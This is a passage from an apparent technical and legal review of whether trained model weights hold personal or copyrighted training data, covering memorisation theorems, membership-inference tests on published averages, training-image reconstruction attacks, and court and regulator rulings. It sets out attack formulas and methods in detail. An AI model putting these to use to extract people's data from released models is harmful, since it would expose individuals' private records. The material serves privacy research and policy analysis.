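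The paper's technical argument is that a model splits a name such as Mia Müller into fragments ("M", "ia", "Mü", "ller") and learns only how fragments relate to one another. It contrasts this with encryption, where a key restores the original text. The point about splitting is weak, because splitting text into tokens is reversible. The paper is correct that the full training data can't be reconstructed from a large language model, because the model has too little room to store it all. However, the model may still hold one person's details, so it doesn't follow that it stores no personal data.

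The commissioner replies that extracting training data takes expertise and access to the original data to check the results, and that this may be a disproportionate effort under EU case law. The paper also cites the Danish data protection authority, which compares a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results. The census reconstruction undermines this comparison because it worked from published tables that were also aggregates.

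Germany's federal data protection commissioner has since taken a different position. When opening a public consultation on AI models, BfDI (2025) stated that such models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that models which memorise personal data count as personal data themselves.

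In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court reached a conclusion about images similar to Hamburg's. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, Stability's image generator, was an infringing copy of its photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this claim in November 2025, writing that the weights "are purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

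But the ruling is weak evidence about what weights contain. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, both sides had agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training images, so the court didn't have to decide the question.

The ruling may also not be final, because the judge gave Getty permission to appeal (Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*). Getty argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). A win for Getty on this point would change what the law counts as a copy, but it wouldn't show that the weights store any images.

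### Room for a few whole texts

The 0.002 bits per token is an average, and a model doesn't have to divide its capacity evenly. At 4 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens takes up 400,000 bits, so Llama 3 8B could hold about 70,000 such books if it stored nothing else. The counting argument is therefore consistent with the nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that Cooper and colleagues obtained from a larger Llama model.

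Repetition can concentrate a model's capacity on particular texts. In their experiments with real text, Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates, and once the dataset was large enough, the models completed training texts no more often than texts outside the training set. Without this filtering, a famous passage can appear in a training set many times, and the planted identifiers show how much repetition can increase storage. Limited capacity is good protection for an average text that appears once, but much weaker protection for someone whose name and address appear together on hundreds of web pages.

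## The view that some records leak and most do not

The third view holds that when some training records are unusual, a model with room for only part of its data can't be accurate if it stores only general patterns and nothing about individual records. Its supporters rely on theorems with a more modest aim than Dinur and Nissim's. Some prove that an accurate model must memorise part of its data, and others concern membership inference. Neither kind requires the attacker to know which records went into each published number.

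### Why accurate models fit rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) set out to explain why the best image classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, including wrong ones. He starts by observing that a class such as "bird" contains many subpopulations, for example one species photographed in flight. A few are common and many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail, so many subpopulations appear exactly once in a training set.

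Some of these single examples, or singletons, come from subpopulations that make up roughly one in $n$ of all photographs. Similar photographs will appear often enough for the label to be worth learning. Others come from subpopulations so rare that their labels are practically useless. A learner with only one example from each subpopulation can't distinguish the two kinds, so it has to fit both to be sure of fitting the useful ones.

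Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets it right mainly because that example was in the training set:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i]$$

If the two probabilities are 95 and 20 percent, the score is 0.75, and he suggests 0.5 as a possible cut-off. His theorem puts a price on leaving singletons unfitted:

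$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1 \times (\text{expected number of singletons the model gets wrong})$$

Here $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once in the training data. Suppose there are $n = 50{,}000$ examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17 percent of the examples are singletons, meaning that no other example comes from the same subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a model that can only guess the singletons' labels has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of 15 percent.

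The result depends on the shape of the tail. If no subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$, ignoring the singletons barely reduces accuracy. Feldman's evidence that real data have the required long tail comes from photograph collections whose subpopulations people have labelled, and from tasks with more than 10,000 fine-grained classes. He also assumes that fitting one example changes the model's predictions on similar ones. He shows this for some linear classifiers and considers it likely for neural networks.

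Experiments support the argument. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found memorised examples in standard image datasets, and accuracy fell significantly when they removed those examples from training. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) treats the language results as further confirmation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

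Feldman's theorem, however, is of very little use for inverting weights. It concerns labels, and a label chosen from ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. A model could memorise every label in its training set without storing a recognisable part of any photograph.

### Tasks that force a model to store whole records

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument from labels to entire records. In one of its tasks, each record is a list of $d$ bits and belongs to one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the bits at a few positions, and coin tosses decide the rest. The model has to name the cluster of a new record. With 10,000 positions and 1,000 clusters, it is enough for each cluster to fix roughly 3 percent of the positions.

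A learner that has seen many records from a cluster can compare them and keep only the positions that never change. If it has seen only one, any position might be fixed, so discarding information lowers its accuracy. It therefore has to store a large part of the record, even though about 97 percent of the bits are random and unrelated to the cluster.

Their other task imitates language modelling. Each subpopulation has a secret string of $d$ random bits, and a training record gives the beginning of the string, cut off at a random point, together with the next bit. The model has to continue a different beginning of the same string. For a single string without errors, a model whose error rate is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible must store at least

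$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\big(1 - h(2\epsilon)\big)$$

bits about its training record, where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If $d$ is 999 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, that is 429 of the record's 500 bits on average. When the records contain random errors, the learner can't recognise them from one copy, so the model has to store the errors too.

To separate what a model stores about its records from what it has learned about the world, Brown and colleagues imagine an observer who already knows the whole population $P$. They measure how much the model $M$ reduces this observer's uncertainty $H$ about the dataset $X$:

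$$I(X; M \mid P) = H(X \mid P) - H(X \mid M, P)$$

In both tasks, every learner close to the best possible accuracy reveals a constant fraction of all $nd$ bits in the dataset. In the string task, it reveals almost everything about a large subset of the records. This holds for any training algorithm and any type of model.

The theorems don't guarantee that anyone can read these bits out efficiently, so the researchers also tried it. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on artificial cluster data, then attacked them using only their outputs. One simple attack searched for the input that the model most confidently assigns to a given cluster. On average, the attacks recovered more than 97 percent of the singletons' bits, whereas guessing would recover about half.

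### How far real data fit the theorems

Brown and colleagues' result depends on many subpopulations appearing only once in the data. With $N$ equally common subpopulations and $N$ records, about 37 percent of the records are singletons, meaning the only record from their subpopulation. If the number of records is a large enough multiple of $N \log N$, there are probably no singletons left, and the model can be far smaller. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) also finds that memorisation is necessary when a learner has a single relevant example, again for records made of many bits.

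The proofs also assume that the subpopulations are independent, so nothing a model learns about one helps with another. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption greatly simplifies language and images. A model trained on thousands of letters can learn that a reference number at the top rarely affects the text below, and apply this to a kind of letter it has seen only once. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their results to hold without independence, but they haven't proved any. According to the 2025 survey, it is also unclear how well such results carry over to more typical datasets.

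Large language models can't meet the theorems' conditions for most of their training data. In the theorems' artificial tasks, a near-optimal model needs the capacity to store a constant fraction of its dataset, while Llama 3 8B has the capacity to store about one part in 2,000. Either its predictions aren't near-optimal, or most of its training text is unlike those tasks. The theorems are a better guide to models with ample capacity relative to their data, such as those fine-tuned on small datasets.

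Another objection is that the theorems prove some records must leak but don't show which ones. Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data and needn't match any category a person would recognise. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' notes therefore can't use the theorems to list the patients at risk.

The theorems predict that a model stores examples it has seen once, but the adapter that Tan and colleagues trained stored far more of the identifiers that were repeated. Exact copies explain part of the difference. A learner can find out which details vary from ten different photographs of a species, but not from ten copies of one photograph. Exact repetition therefore increases the benefit of fitting a record without helping the model decide which details to drop. A model with limited capacity also gains more by storing text that recurs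 often.

### Finding one person in published averages

In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn a single bit about a person, whether their record is in the dataset, and can collect evidence for it from every number in a release. Geneticists had been publishing how common each of hundreds of thousands of genetic variants was among the participants in a study. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that someone with a person's DNA profile can use such averages to tell whether that person took part.

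Their test needs three numbers for each variant $j$: its frequency $Y_j$ in the target person (0, 0.5 or 1, because people carry two copies of most genes), its frequency $M_j$ in the study and its frequency $R_j$ in a reference population of similar ancestry. The attacker computes

$$D_j = |Y_j - R_j| - |Y_j - M_j|, \qquad T = \frac{\text{mean of } D_j}{\text{standard deviation of } D_j \,/ \sqrt{s}}$$

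where $s$ is the number of variants. $D_j$ is positive if the target is closer to the study than to the reference population. For an outsider, the positive and negative values should cancel, so $T$ is near zero. Each participant pulls every average slightly towards their own value, which makes $T$ positive.

A simplified case shows why a large number of attributes helps the attacker. Suppose a study of 100 people publishes the share who have each of 10,000 independent yes-or-no attributes, and half of the general population has each one. If a participant has an attribute, the expected share in the study is 50.5 percent instead of 50. Chance moves the share by about 5 percentage points, ten times as much, so a single attribute reveals almost nothing. But over $s$ attributes the participant's pull adds up in proportion to $s$, while the chance movements partly cancel and grow only as $\sqrt{s}$.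 With 10,000 attributes,

$$T \approx \frac{0.005}{0.05/\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 10$$

An outsider's $T$ rarely exceeds 3. A participant's $T$ in this example is about $\sqrt{s/n}$ for a study of $n$ people with $s$ attributes each, so 100 attributes in a study of 100 people would give a $T$ of only about 1.

Homer and colleagues tested the method on real DNA mixtures. In mixtures of DNA from more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives, including people who supplied about 0.2 percent of the DNA. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, responded by severely restricting access to such averages from the studies they fund.

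### How much error the attack tolerates

In the simplified case, suppose the publisher adds random noise of about 15 percentage points to each share, three times the chance movement. $T$ falls from 10 to about 3.2, but 100,000 attributes raise it back to 10. In a count of 100 people, this noise is about 15 people, which is more than $\sqrt{n}$ and so too large for Dinur and Nissim's efficient attack.

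Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, proved a general version. They code each attribute as 1 or −1. The attacker has the target's record $y$, the published averages $q$ and the record $z$ of just one other person from the same population, and concludes that the target is in the data if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} y_j q_j - \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j q_j > \sqrt{8d \ln(1/\delta)}$$

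This test wrongly flags an outsider as a participant with probability at most $\delta$. If the number of attributes $d$ is at least on the order of $n^2 \log(1/\delta)$, the test identifies at least one participant with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the publisher also computes the release from the averages alone, the test identifies any given participant with that probability. For 50 people, 500,000 attributes and a $\delta$ of 1 percent, the threshold is about 4,290. A participant scores about 6,670 if the averages are exact and the population's true averages are spread evenly from −1 to 1.

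The theorem holds even if each average is systematically wrong by a constant amount, however large the study. With evenly spread population averages, it still holds for an error of a third on this scale, or about 17 percentage points. Reconstruction, by contrast, requires errors in averages well below $1/\sqrt{n}$. When the averages are more accurate, the attacker needs fewer attributes. If each average is accurate to within $\alpha$, about $\alpha^2 n^2$ attributes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, but the attacker needs on the order of $\log(n)/\alpha^2$ reference people. This version detects about $1/\alpha^2$ participants.

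In return, the attacker must already have the target's full record, and the attributes must be independent in the population. The publisher also must not know the population's averages in advance, because a publisher who did could release those averages and ignore the data.

### From averages to trained models

After the first training step on the whole dataset, a model's weights are much like published averages, because the step depends only on the average of the records' gradients. Each record's gradient corresponds to a list of attributes, one for every weight. Dwork and colleagues also mention an earlier attack that used exact regression coefficients instead of averages and worked about as well.

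For a language model, this comparison greatly overestimates the danger. Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens per weight, which gives a model 50 weights for each 1,000-token document. If every weight were an independent average, $T$ would be about $\sqrt{50}$, or 7, and membership inference would almost never fail, but their attack did only moderately better than guessing. Many weights evidently carry overlapping information, and later training steps no longer average over a fixed set of attributes.

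Recent theorems cover trained models directly, but only when the loss is convex in the weights (bowl-shaped), as it is in linear and logistic regression but generally not in neural networks. In *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) pair each training record with a decoy from the same population and ask how many bits the model reveals about which record in each pair was in the training set. In the general convex case, a learner whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum must, on some problems, reveal at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, so making the error ten times smaller raises this minimum a hundredfold. If the loss curves steeply in every direction, the minimum is on the order of $1/\varepsilon$. They also construct problems in which an attacker can identify a significant fraction of the training records.

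Voitovych and Haghifam (2025), in *On Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found a sharp error threshold for the hard problems they study. Every algorithm that uses its data efficiently and gets its error below the threshold exposes a constant fraction of its records to membership inference. Above the threshold, some algorithms expose none. This supports the idea that accuracy comes with leakage, but it also shows that a developer who accepts a less accurate model can sometimes avoid the leakage.

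### A European regulator and a Munich court

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, takes a position close to this view. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that authorities must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. It rejects the general rule, proposed that year by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that models contain no personal data.

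A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and the opinion lists membership inference among the risks. A model can therefore fail because of a few people's records, even if it has kept nothing about anyone else. Some models fail by design, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

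If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, EU data protection law no longer applies to running it, as long as running it involves no other personal data. If the model still contains personal data, authorities will consider whether a company deploying it checked beforehand how the developer had trained it.

The Munich Regional Court reached a similar conclusion about song lyrics in a copyright case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, the court ruled on 11 November 2025 that memorising lyrics inside a model and delivering them to a user are both acts of reproduction. It was convinced that the lyrics could be reproduced from ChatGPT's models, and considered it irrelevant that the parameters store them as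 probabilities. It also held that an exception for text and data mining covered copying to prepare the training data, but not the training itself.

The same court ruled against Suno, a US company whose software generates music, in July 2026. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court again found that the model had memorised the works at issue, in this case six sample compositions. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards some of the original recording.

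The Munich ruling and the English ruling in *Getty Images v Stability AI* rested on different facts. In the English case both sides agreed that the weights stored no visual information, whereas the Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce the works. The Freelance considers the rulings directly contradictory, but these facts make them easier to reconcile. Different models can retain different amounts, and a single model can store one song but not another.

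Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the OpenAI ruling treats incidental memorisation as copying and stretches the legal meaning of "reproduction". The objection concerns what the law should prohibit and doesn't challenge the finding that the lyrics were recoverable. The MP3 comparison is factually limited, because a player can restore a whole song from any intact MP3 file, while a model may return only a few of the songs in its training data. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a songwriter who claims that a model has memorised a song would still need evidence about that song.

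## Whether a network's weights fix its training set uniquely

The three views disagree first about uniqueness. If several training sets fit the released weights equally well, an attacker can't tell from the weights alone which one the developer used. For large language models, counting bits per token has already ruled out a unique answer. The dispute is about networks with more weights than numbers in their training data, such as an image classifier trained on a few hundred photographs. Some researchers have rebuilt photographs from such networks, but others have proved that infinitely many other datasets would fit the same weights.

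### Maximum-margin reconstruction

When a network classifies every training record correctly and confidently, each record's own gradient is close to zero. An attacker then learns little from knowing that the gradients add up to zero, because the gradients of any other records the network classifies confidently do too. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, found a better equation by training networks far beyond this point.

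Once all the labels are right, the training program can always lower the loss a little more by making the weights larger. The weights grow without limit, but theorists proved in 2019 and 2020 that for many networks their proportions settle down. Write the two labels as $y_i = 1$ and $y_i = -1$, and suppose the network chooses between them by the sign of its output. Apart from their overall size, the weights then approach a solution of the maximum-margin problem:

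$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every record } i$$

This means finding the smallest weights that put every record on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. (Strictly, the weights approach a stationary point, which may not be the best solution.) Such weights satisfy

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

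so they are a weighted sum of the output's gradients at the training records. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ is zero for every record beyond the margin.

A classifier with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has three training records: (1, 0) and (0, 1) with label 1, and (−3, −3) with label −1. The smallest weights that give every record a margin of at least 1 are (1, 1). For this classifier, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the record, and (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output for (−3, −3) is −6, far beyond the margin, so the weights would be the same without that record.

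The attacker has the weights and searches for records and multipliers that satisfy the equation. Haim and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the candidates by gradient descent. They used twice as many candidates as training images, since an attacker might know only an upper limit on the number of images. They assumed only one thing about the data, that pixel values lie in a known range.

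Haim and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 500 images, either handwritten digits (labelled odd or even) or small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection (labelled animal or vehicle). They trained each network for a million passes through its data. The attack recovered dozens of the images, slightly noisy but easy to recognise, and the good reconstructions were of images on the margin. Larger training sets made the attack harder, and the largest set tested had 1,000 images. The attack also needed the first layer's starting weights to be unusually small.

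Haim and colleagues ran the search 100 times with different settings, which produced 100,000 candidates for 500 images. To find the good ones, they compared the candidates with the real training images, which an attacker doesn't have. They also acknowledged that nothing guaranteed a unique solution and that they didn't fully understand why the search found real images.

### More classes and other optimisers

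*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) extended the attack to networks that choose among more than two classes. With 500 training photographs, the attack recovered many more from a ten-class network than from a two-class one, probably because more classes put more records on a margin. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also increased the number recovered and removed the need for small starting weights.

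The attack's largest test used 5,000 photographs in 100 classes. Most of these lay on or near the margin, but the attack recovered only a few dozen well. Being on the margin is necessary for recovery by this method but far from sufficient.

The equation also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares plain gradient descent with Adam, a widely used optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately. Under idealised conditions, Adam leads to weights that satisfy a much weaker equation. It depends on which weights are tied for the largest absolute value and on their signs, but not on the sizes of the other weights. This typically gives at most one equation for each record on the margin. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 unknown pixel values, so one equation can't determine it.

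The experiments by Habani and colleagues were consistent with this analysis. They scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1 for similarity to the matching training image, treated anything above 0.4 as recognisable, and averaged the 30 best scores. For networks trained on 100 photographs of animals and vehicles, the average was 0.70 with Muon, 0.62 with gradient descent and 0.15 with Adam. These results show that two developers who use the same data and architecture but different optimisers can release weights that differ greatly in how hard they are to invert. Habani and colleagues don't claim that Adam protects privacy in general, since a different attack might use other information in the weights.

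### How many parameters are enough

The maximum-margin equation is one equation per weight, and the unknowns are the pixel values and the multipliers. Haim and colleagues' photograph classifier has about 4.1 million weights, while 500 photographs contain 1.5 million pixel values. Haim and colleagues argued informally that having more equations than unknowns is a reason to expect the attack to work.

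Iurada and colleagues turned this argument into a rule. If $n$ records have $d$ numbers each, an attacker can recover all of them when the number of parameters $p$ is far greater than $dn$. To study the rule, they used a random features model, a network with one hidden layer in which only the last layer learns:

$$f(x) = \varphi(x) \cdot \theta, \qquad \varphi(x) = \phi(Vx)$$

Here $V$ is a fixed table of random numbers, and $\phi$ is the activation function, which the model applies to each entry of $Vx$. The result, $\varphi(x)$, is a list of $p$ numbers called the features of $x$. If training starts from zero and minimises the squared error, the final weights are a weighted sum of the training records' features:

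$$\theta^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \varphi(x_i)$$

The attacker looks for $n$ records whose features can be combined to give $\theta^*$.

In their experiment with frogs and trucks, $dn$ is 307,200. The model fits all the labels once it has 100 parameters, one per photograph, but the reconstruction error stays high until $p$ is around $dn$. It then falls, and at $p = 10dn$ the reconstructed photographs look the same as the originals. The attacker also needs $V$, which has 9.4 billion entries when $p = 10dn$. A developer who releases the model must release $V$ too, because the model can't run without it.

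The rule does not predict the success of every attack, as a comparison of three experiments shows.

| | Parameters | Numbers in the data | Ratio | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haim and colleagues, 500 photographs | 4.1 million | 1.5 million | 2.7 | Dozens |
| Buzaglo and colleagues, 5,000 photographs | 132 million | 15.4 million | 8.6 | A few dozen |
| Iurada and colleagues, 100 photographs | 3.1 million | 0.3 million | 10 | All |

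Buzaglo and colleagues used nearly as many parameters per photograph as Iurada and colleagues but recovered only about 1 percent of the photographs. A high ratio makes it possible for the weights to determine the data, but it doesn't ensure that training puts every record into the equation or that the attacker's search succeeds.

### What the theorems prove

Iurada and colleagues prove two theorems about the random features model when $p$ is much larger than $dn$. Both assume that the attacker knows the subspace spanned by the training features, which is the set of all weighted sums of those features. The first theorem shows that, for general $n$, if the features of $n$ candidates span this subspace, then each candidate is almost certainly close to a real training record. However, several candidates could be close to the same record, leaving others unrecovered. The second theorem rules this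 out, but only for $n = 2$.

A real attacker doesn't know the subspace, only the released weights $\theta^*$, which are a single point in it. With two training records, the subspace is a plane, and infinitely many planes contain the line through the origin and $\theta^*$. The theorems therefore don't settle whether a different set of records could also produce $\theta^*$.

The evidence that $\theta^*$ is enough to determine the training set is experimental. Iurada and colleagues searched for records that reproduced $\theta^*$, and when $p$ exceeded $dn$, the records they found also spanned the training features almost exactly. They say it remains to be proved that every perfect solution to this search is the real training set and that gradient methods can find it efficiently.

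The choice of activation function matters even when a network has plenty of parameters. In one run, the reconstruction contained negatives of some photographs, with light and dark reversed. The model used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU lacks the properties required by the proof to distinguish a record from its negative. Replacing it with the sum of ReLU and another function, tanh, solved the problem.

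Iurada and colleagues also recovered photographs from ordinary networks, including residual networks, a standard design for image recognition. For these networks, they counted only the last layer's parameters. In a test with 100 photographs in ten classes, the last layer had 1.2 million parameters, or four times $dn$, but the whole network had about 379 million. The attacker also knew the last layer's starting weights. The method therefore works beyond random features, but under conditions that strongly favour the attacker.

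Iurada and colleagues suspect that, below the threshold, nobody can reconstruct the whole dataset without extra knowledge, though a model might still memorise some unusual records.

### A guarantee for networks of finite width

An earlier proof that weights alone can reveal all the training data covered only infinitely wide networks. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for random features models of finite width and drops the assumption that the attacker knows the subspace. If the model is wide enough and the attacker finds the best possible solution, then with high probability every training record has a reconstruction closer to it than the smallest distance between any two training records.

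The theorem assumes that all the records have the same known length, that no two are too close together, and that every record contributes a minimum amount to the weights. The activation function must be bounded, as tanh is, which excludes ReLU. The required width is also enormous. It grows in proportion to

$$d \left( \frac{\sum_i |a_i| + \sum_i |\hat a_i|}{c} \right)^4$$

where $a_i$ are the true coefficients, $\hat a_i$ are the ones the attacker finds, and $c$ is a lower limit on the size of the true ones. The fraction is at least $n$, so the width must grow at least as fast as $dn^4$. For 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, $dn^4$ is about 307 billion, a million times $dn$, even before multiplying by the constants in the theorem. The successful experiments used far smaller models, so the theorem doesn't yet explain them.

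Tansley and colleagues show that $d$ can be replaced by a smaller number if the records lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. In networks with one hidden layer, the change in the first layer's weights during training approximately reveals this subspace, and searching only within it improved the reconstructions.

All of these methods use the change from the starting weights to the final ones, so the attacker has to know the starting weights. In the random features model, these are zero. The attack by Balle and colleagues on other networks also required knowing the starting weights. Haim and colleagues avoided this requirement by training for so long that the starting weights hardly mattered, which few developers would do.

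### Merging and splitting records

In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that the maximum-margin equation does not have a unique solution for ReLU networks. Given the real training set, they constructed other training sets that satisfy the equation exactly.

The method relies on the linear pieces that make up a ReLU network. Each neuron is either on or off for a given record, and as long as no neuron switches, the gradient changes linearly with the record. An attacker can therefore merge two records that have the same label and switch on the same neurons. Replacing them with a suitable weighted average and adding their multipliers together gives the same sum. In the two-weight example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) merge into (0.5, 0.5) with a multiplier of 2. Training on (0.5, 0.5) instead would also have produced the weights (1, 1).

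Splitting is the reverse. The record (0.5, 0.5) can become (100.5, −99.5) and (−99.5, 100.5), each with a multiplier of 1. These also add up to (1, 1), and both lie exactly on the margin. Any number could replace 100, so there are infinitely many such datasets, and they can be arbitrarily far from the real one.

In a ReLU network, a split can normally go only so far before some neuron switches on or off. But at an exact maximum-margin solution, the first layer's weights are sums of training records, so moving an input in any direction perpendicular to every record on the margin has no effect on the network. For networks with one hidden layer, Refael and colleagues prove that this allows splits of unlimited size whenever the training data doesn't span the whole input space. The data can't span it when there are fewer records than numbers per record, as with 500 photographs of 3,072 numbers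 each. Handwritten digits also don't span it if the same corner pixel is black in every image.

Refael and colleagues then tested whether the search finds these false solutions in practice. They trained a network on 500 artificial records of length 1 and started the attack from candidates of various lengths. The reconstructions got worse as the starting length moved further from 1. But every run ended with nearly the same error in the equation, between 330 and 332, so an attacker couldn't have used it to pick the best run.

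In another test, Refael and colleagues added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training photographs without telling the attacker. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions still vaguely resembled a few of the photographs. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely and returned what looked like blends of several photographs. They suggest a secret shift as a possible defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might work it out from the model.

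They also conclude that longer training makes the attack less reliable, because a network closer to the exact solution leaves more room for splits. Haim and colleagues had found that more training improved their reconstructions. The findings are compatible because their attacker knew the range of the pixel values, which rules out the distant splits.

Some networks have further ambiguities by design. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (Elbaz, Yehudai and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers that always give an image and its mirror image the same output. Replacing a training image with its mirror image also leaves the maximum-margin equation satisfied. Standard attacks on these networks tended to return a symmetrical blur, the average of an image and its reflection.

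Machine learning researchers deliberately look for alternative training sets. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* points out that dataset distillation methods search for a smaller dataset that produces the same model as the original.

### Why both sides can be right

The proofs of recovery and non-uniqueness make different assumptions, starting with the activation function. In *Data Reconstruction: Identifiability and Optimization with Sample Splitting*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and an activation function that raises its input to a power. If the power is 1, the maximum-margin equation determines only one weighted sum of the records, and if it is 2, only a table of weighted sums of products, such as one pixel times another. If the power is 3 or more, the equation can determine every record on the margin,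 because merging two records no longer preserves the sum.

This uniqueness theorem requires linearly independent records of length 1 and a very wide network. For a power of 3, the network needs at least $d(d+1)/2$ neurons, or 4.7 million for CIFAR-10 photographs. The margin records must also span the whole input space, because every neuron's weights are a sum of those records. So the theorem doesn't apply to the small datasets for which Refael and colleagues construct their most distant alternatives.

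| | Layers that learn | Activation | Known about the records | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iurada and colleagues | Last only | Smooth in the proof, ReLU in most tests | Number, length | All recovered in tests, partial proof |
| Tansley and colleagues | Last only | Bounded, such as tanh | Number, length | All approximately recoverable in very wide models |
| Shen and colleagues | Both | Power of 3 or more | Length, independence | Margin records unique in very wide networks |
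| Refael and colleagues | Both | ReLU | Nothing | Infinitely many alternatives |

Knowing the records' length removes many alternatives. The average of two different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, so a single merge or split always produces at least one record of the wrong length. If the attacker in the two-weight example knows that both margin records have label 1 and length 1, the solution is unique, because the only points of length 1 with an output of exactly 1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Knowing the number of records helps less, since a merge followed by a split leaves the number unchanged.

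The random first layer in the random features model also matters. Unlike a first layer built from training records, it responds to changes in the input in every direction. With three million random neurons, practically no two photographs switch on exactly the same ones, so there are almost no photographs to merge. This helps explain why Iurada and colleagues could recover photographs from a ReLU model even though their proof excludes ReLU.

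For a fully trained ReLU network, the attacker needs a prior to make up for these missing constraints. Knowing that pixels lie between 0 and 1 rules out splits that go far outside that range. Smaller splits and blends of similar images remain possible, and they may explain some of the noise in Haim and colleagues' results. In a simpler test, Haim and colleagues placed 20 training points on a circle in the plane and recovered all of them with no penalty on the candidates' values. Unlimited splits were impossible in that test because the points span the whole plane.

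The non-uniqueness proof is strong evidence against the claim that exact weights always determine the data. It doesn't show that real photographs are safe from reconstruction, because attackers usually know what photographs look like. It is hard to tell from a reconstructed picture alone how much of it came from the weights and how much from this knowledge.

### False reconstructions and the missing certificate

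An attacker who recovers a realistic photograph still has to decide whether it was in the training set. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, tested this by searching for images that would produce the released weights if used for training. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with at most one hidden layer and varied the starting images for the search.

When the search started from random noise, it ended with images that still looked like noise, even though training on them produced nearly the original weights. When it started from the real training images, it returned those images or something close to them. When it started from other CIFAR-10 photographs, which the network had never seen, it returned them almost unchanged, and training on the results again produced nearly the original weights. An attacker who started with realistic photographs would get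 realistic photographs back and could easily mistake them for training data.

Runkel and colleagues also ran the attack by Buzaglo and colleagues and picked out five realistic results. Four were among the ten reconstructions closest to real training images, but the other ranked only 51st, and nothing in the picture showed that it was a worse match. Runkel and colleagues conclude that some privacy remains, since an attacker without the training data can't tell which reconstructions are real. The protection is limited, because the other four images did come from the training set, and the attacker's doubt would do little to protect a person recognisable in one of them.

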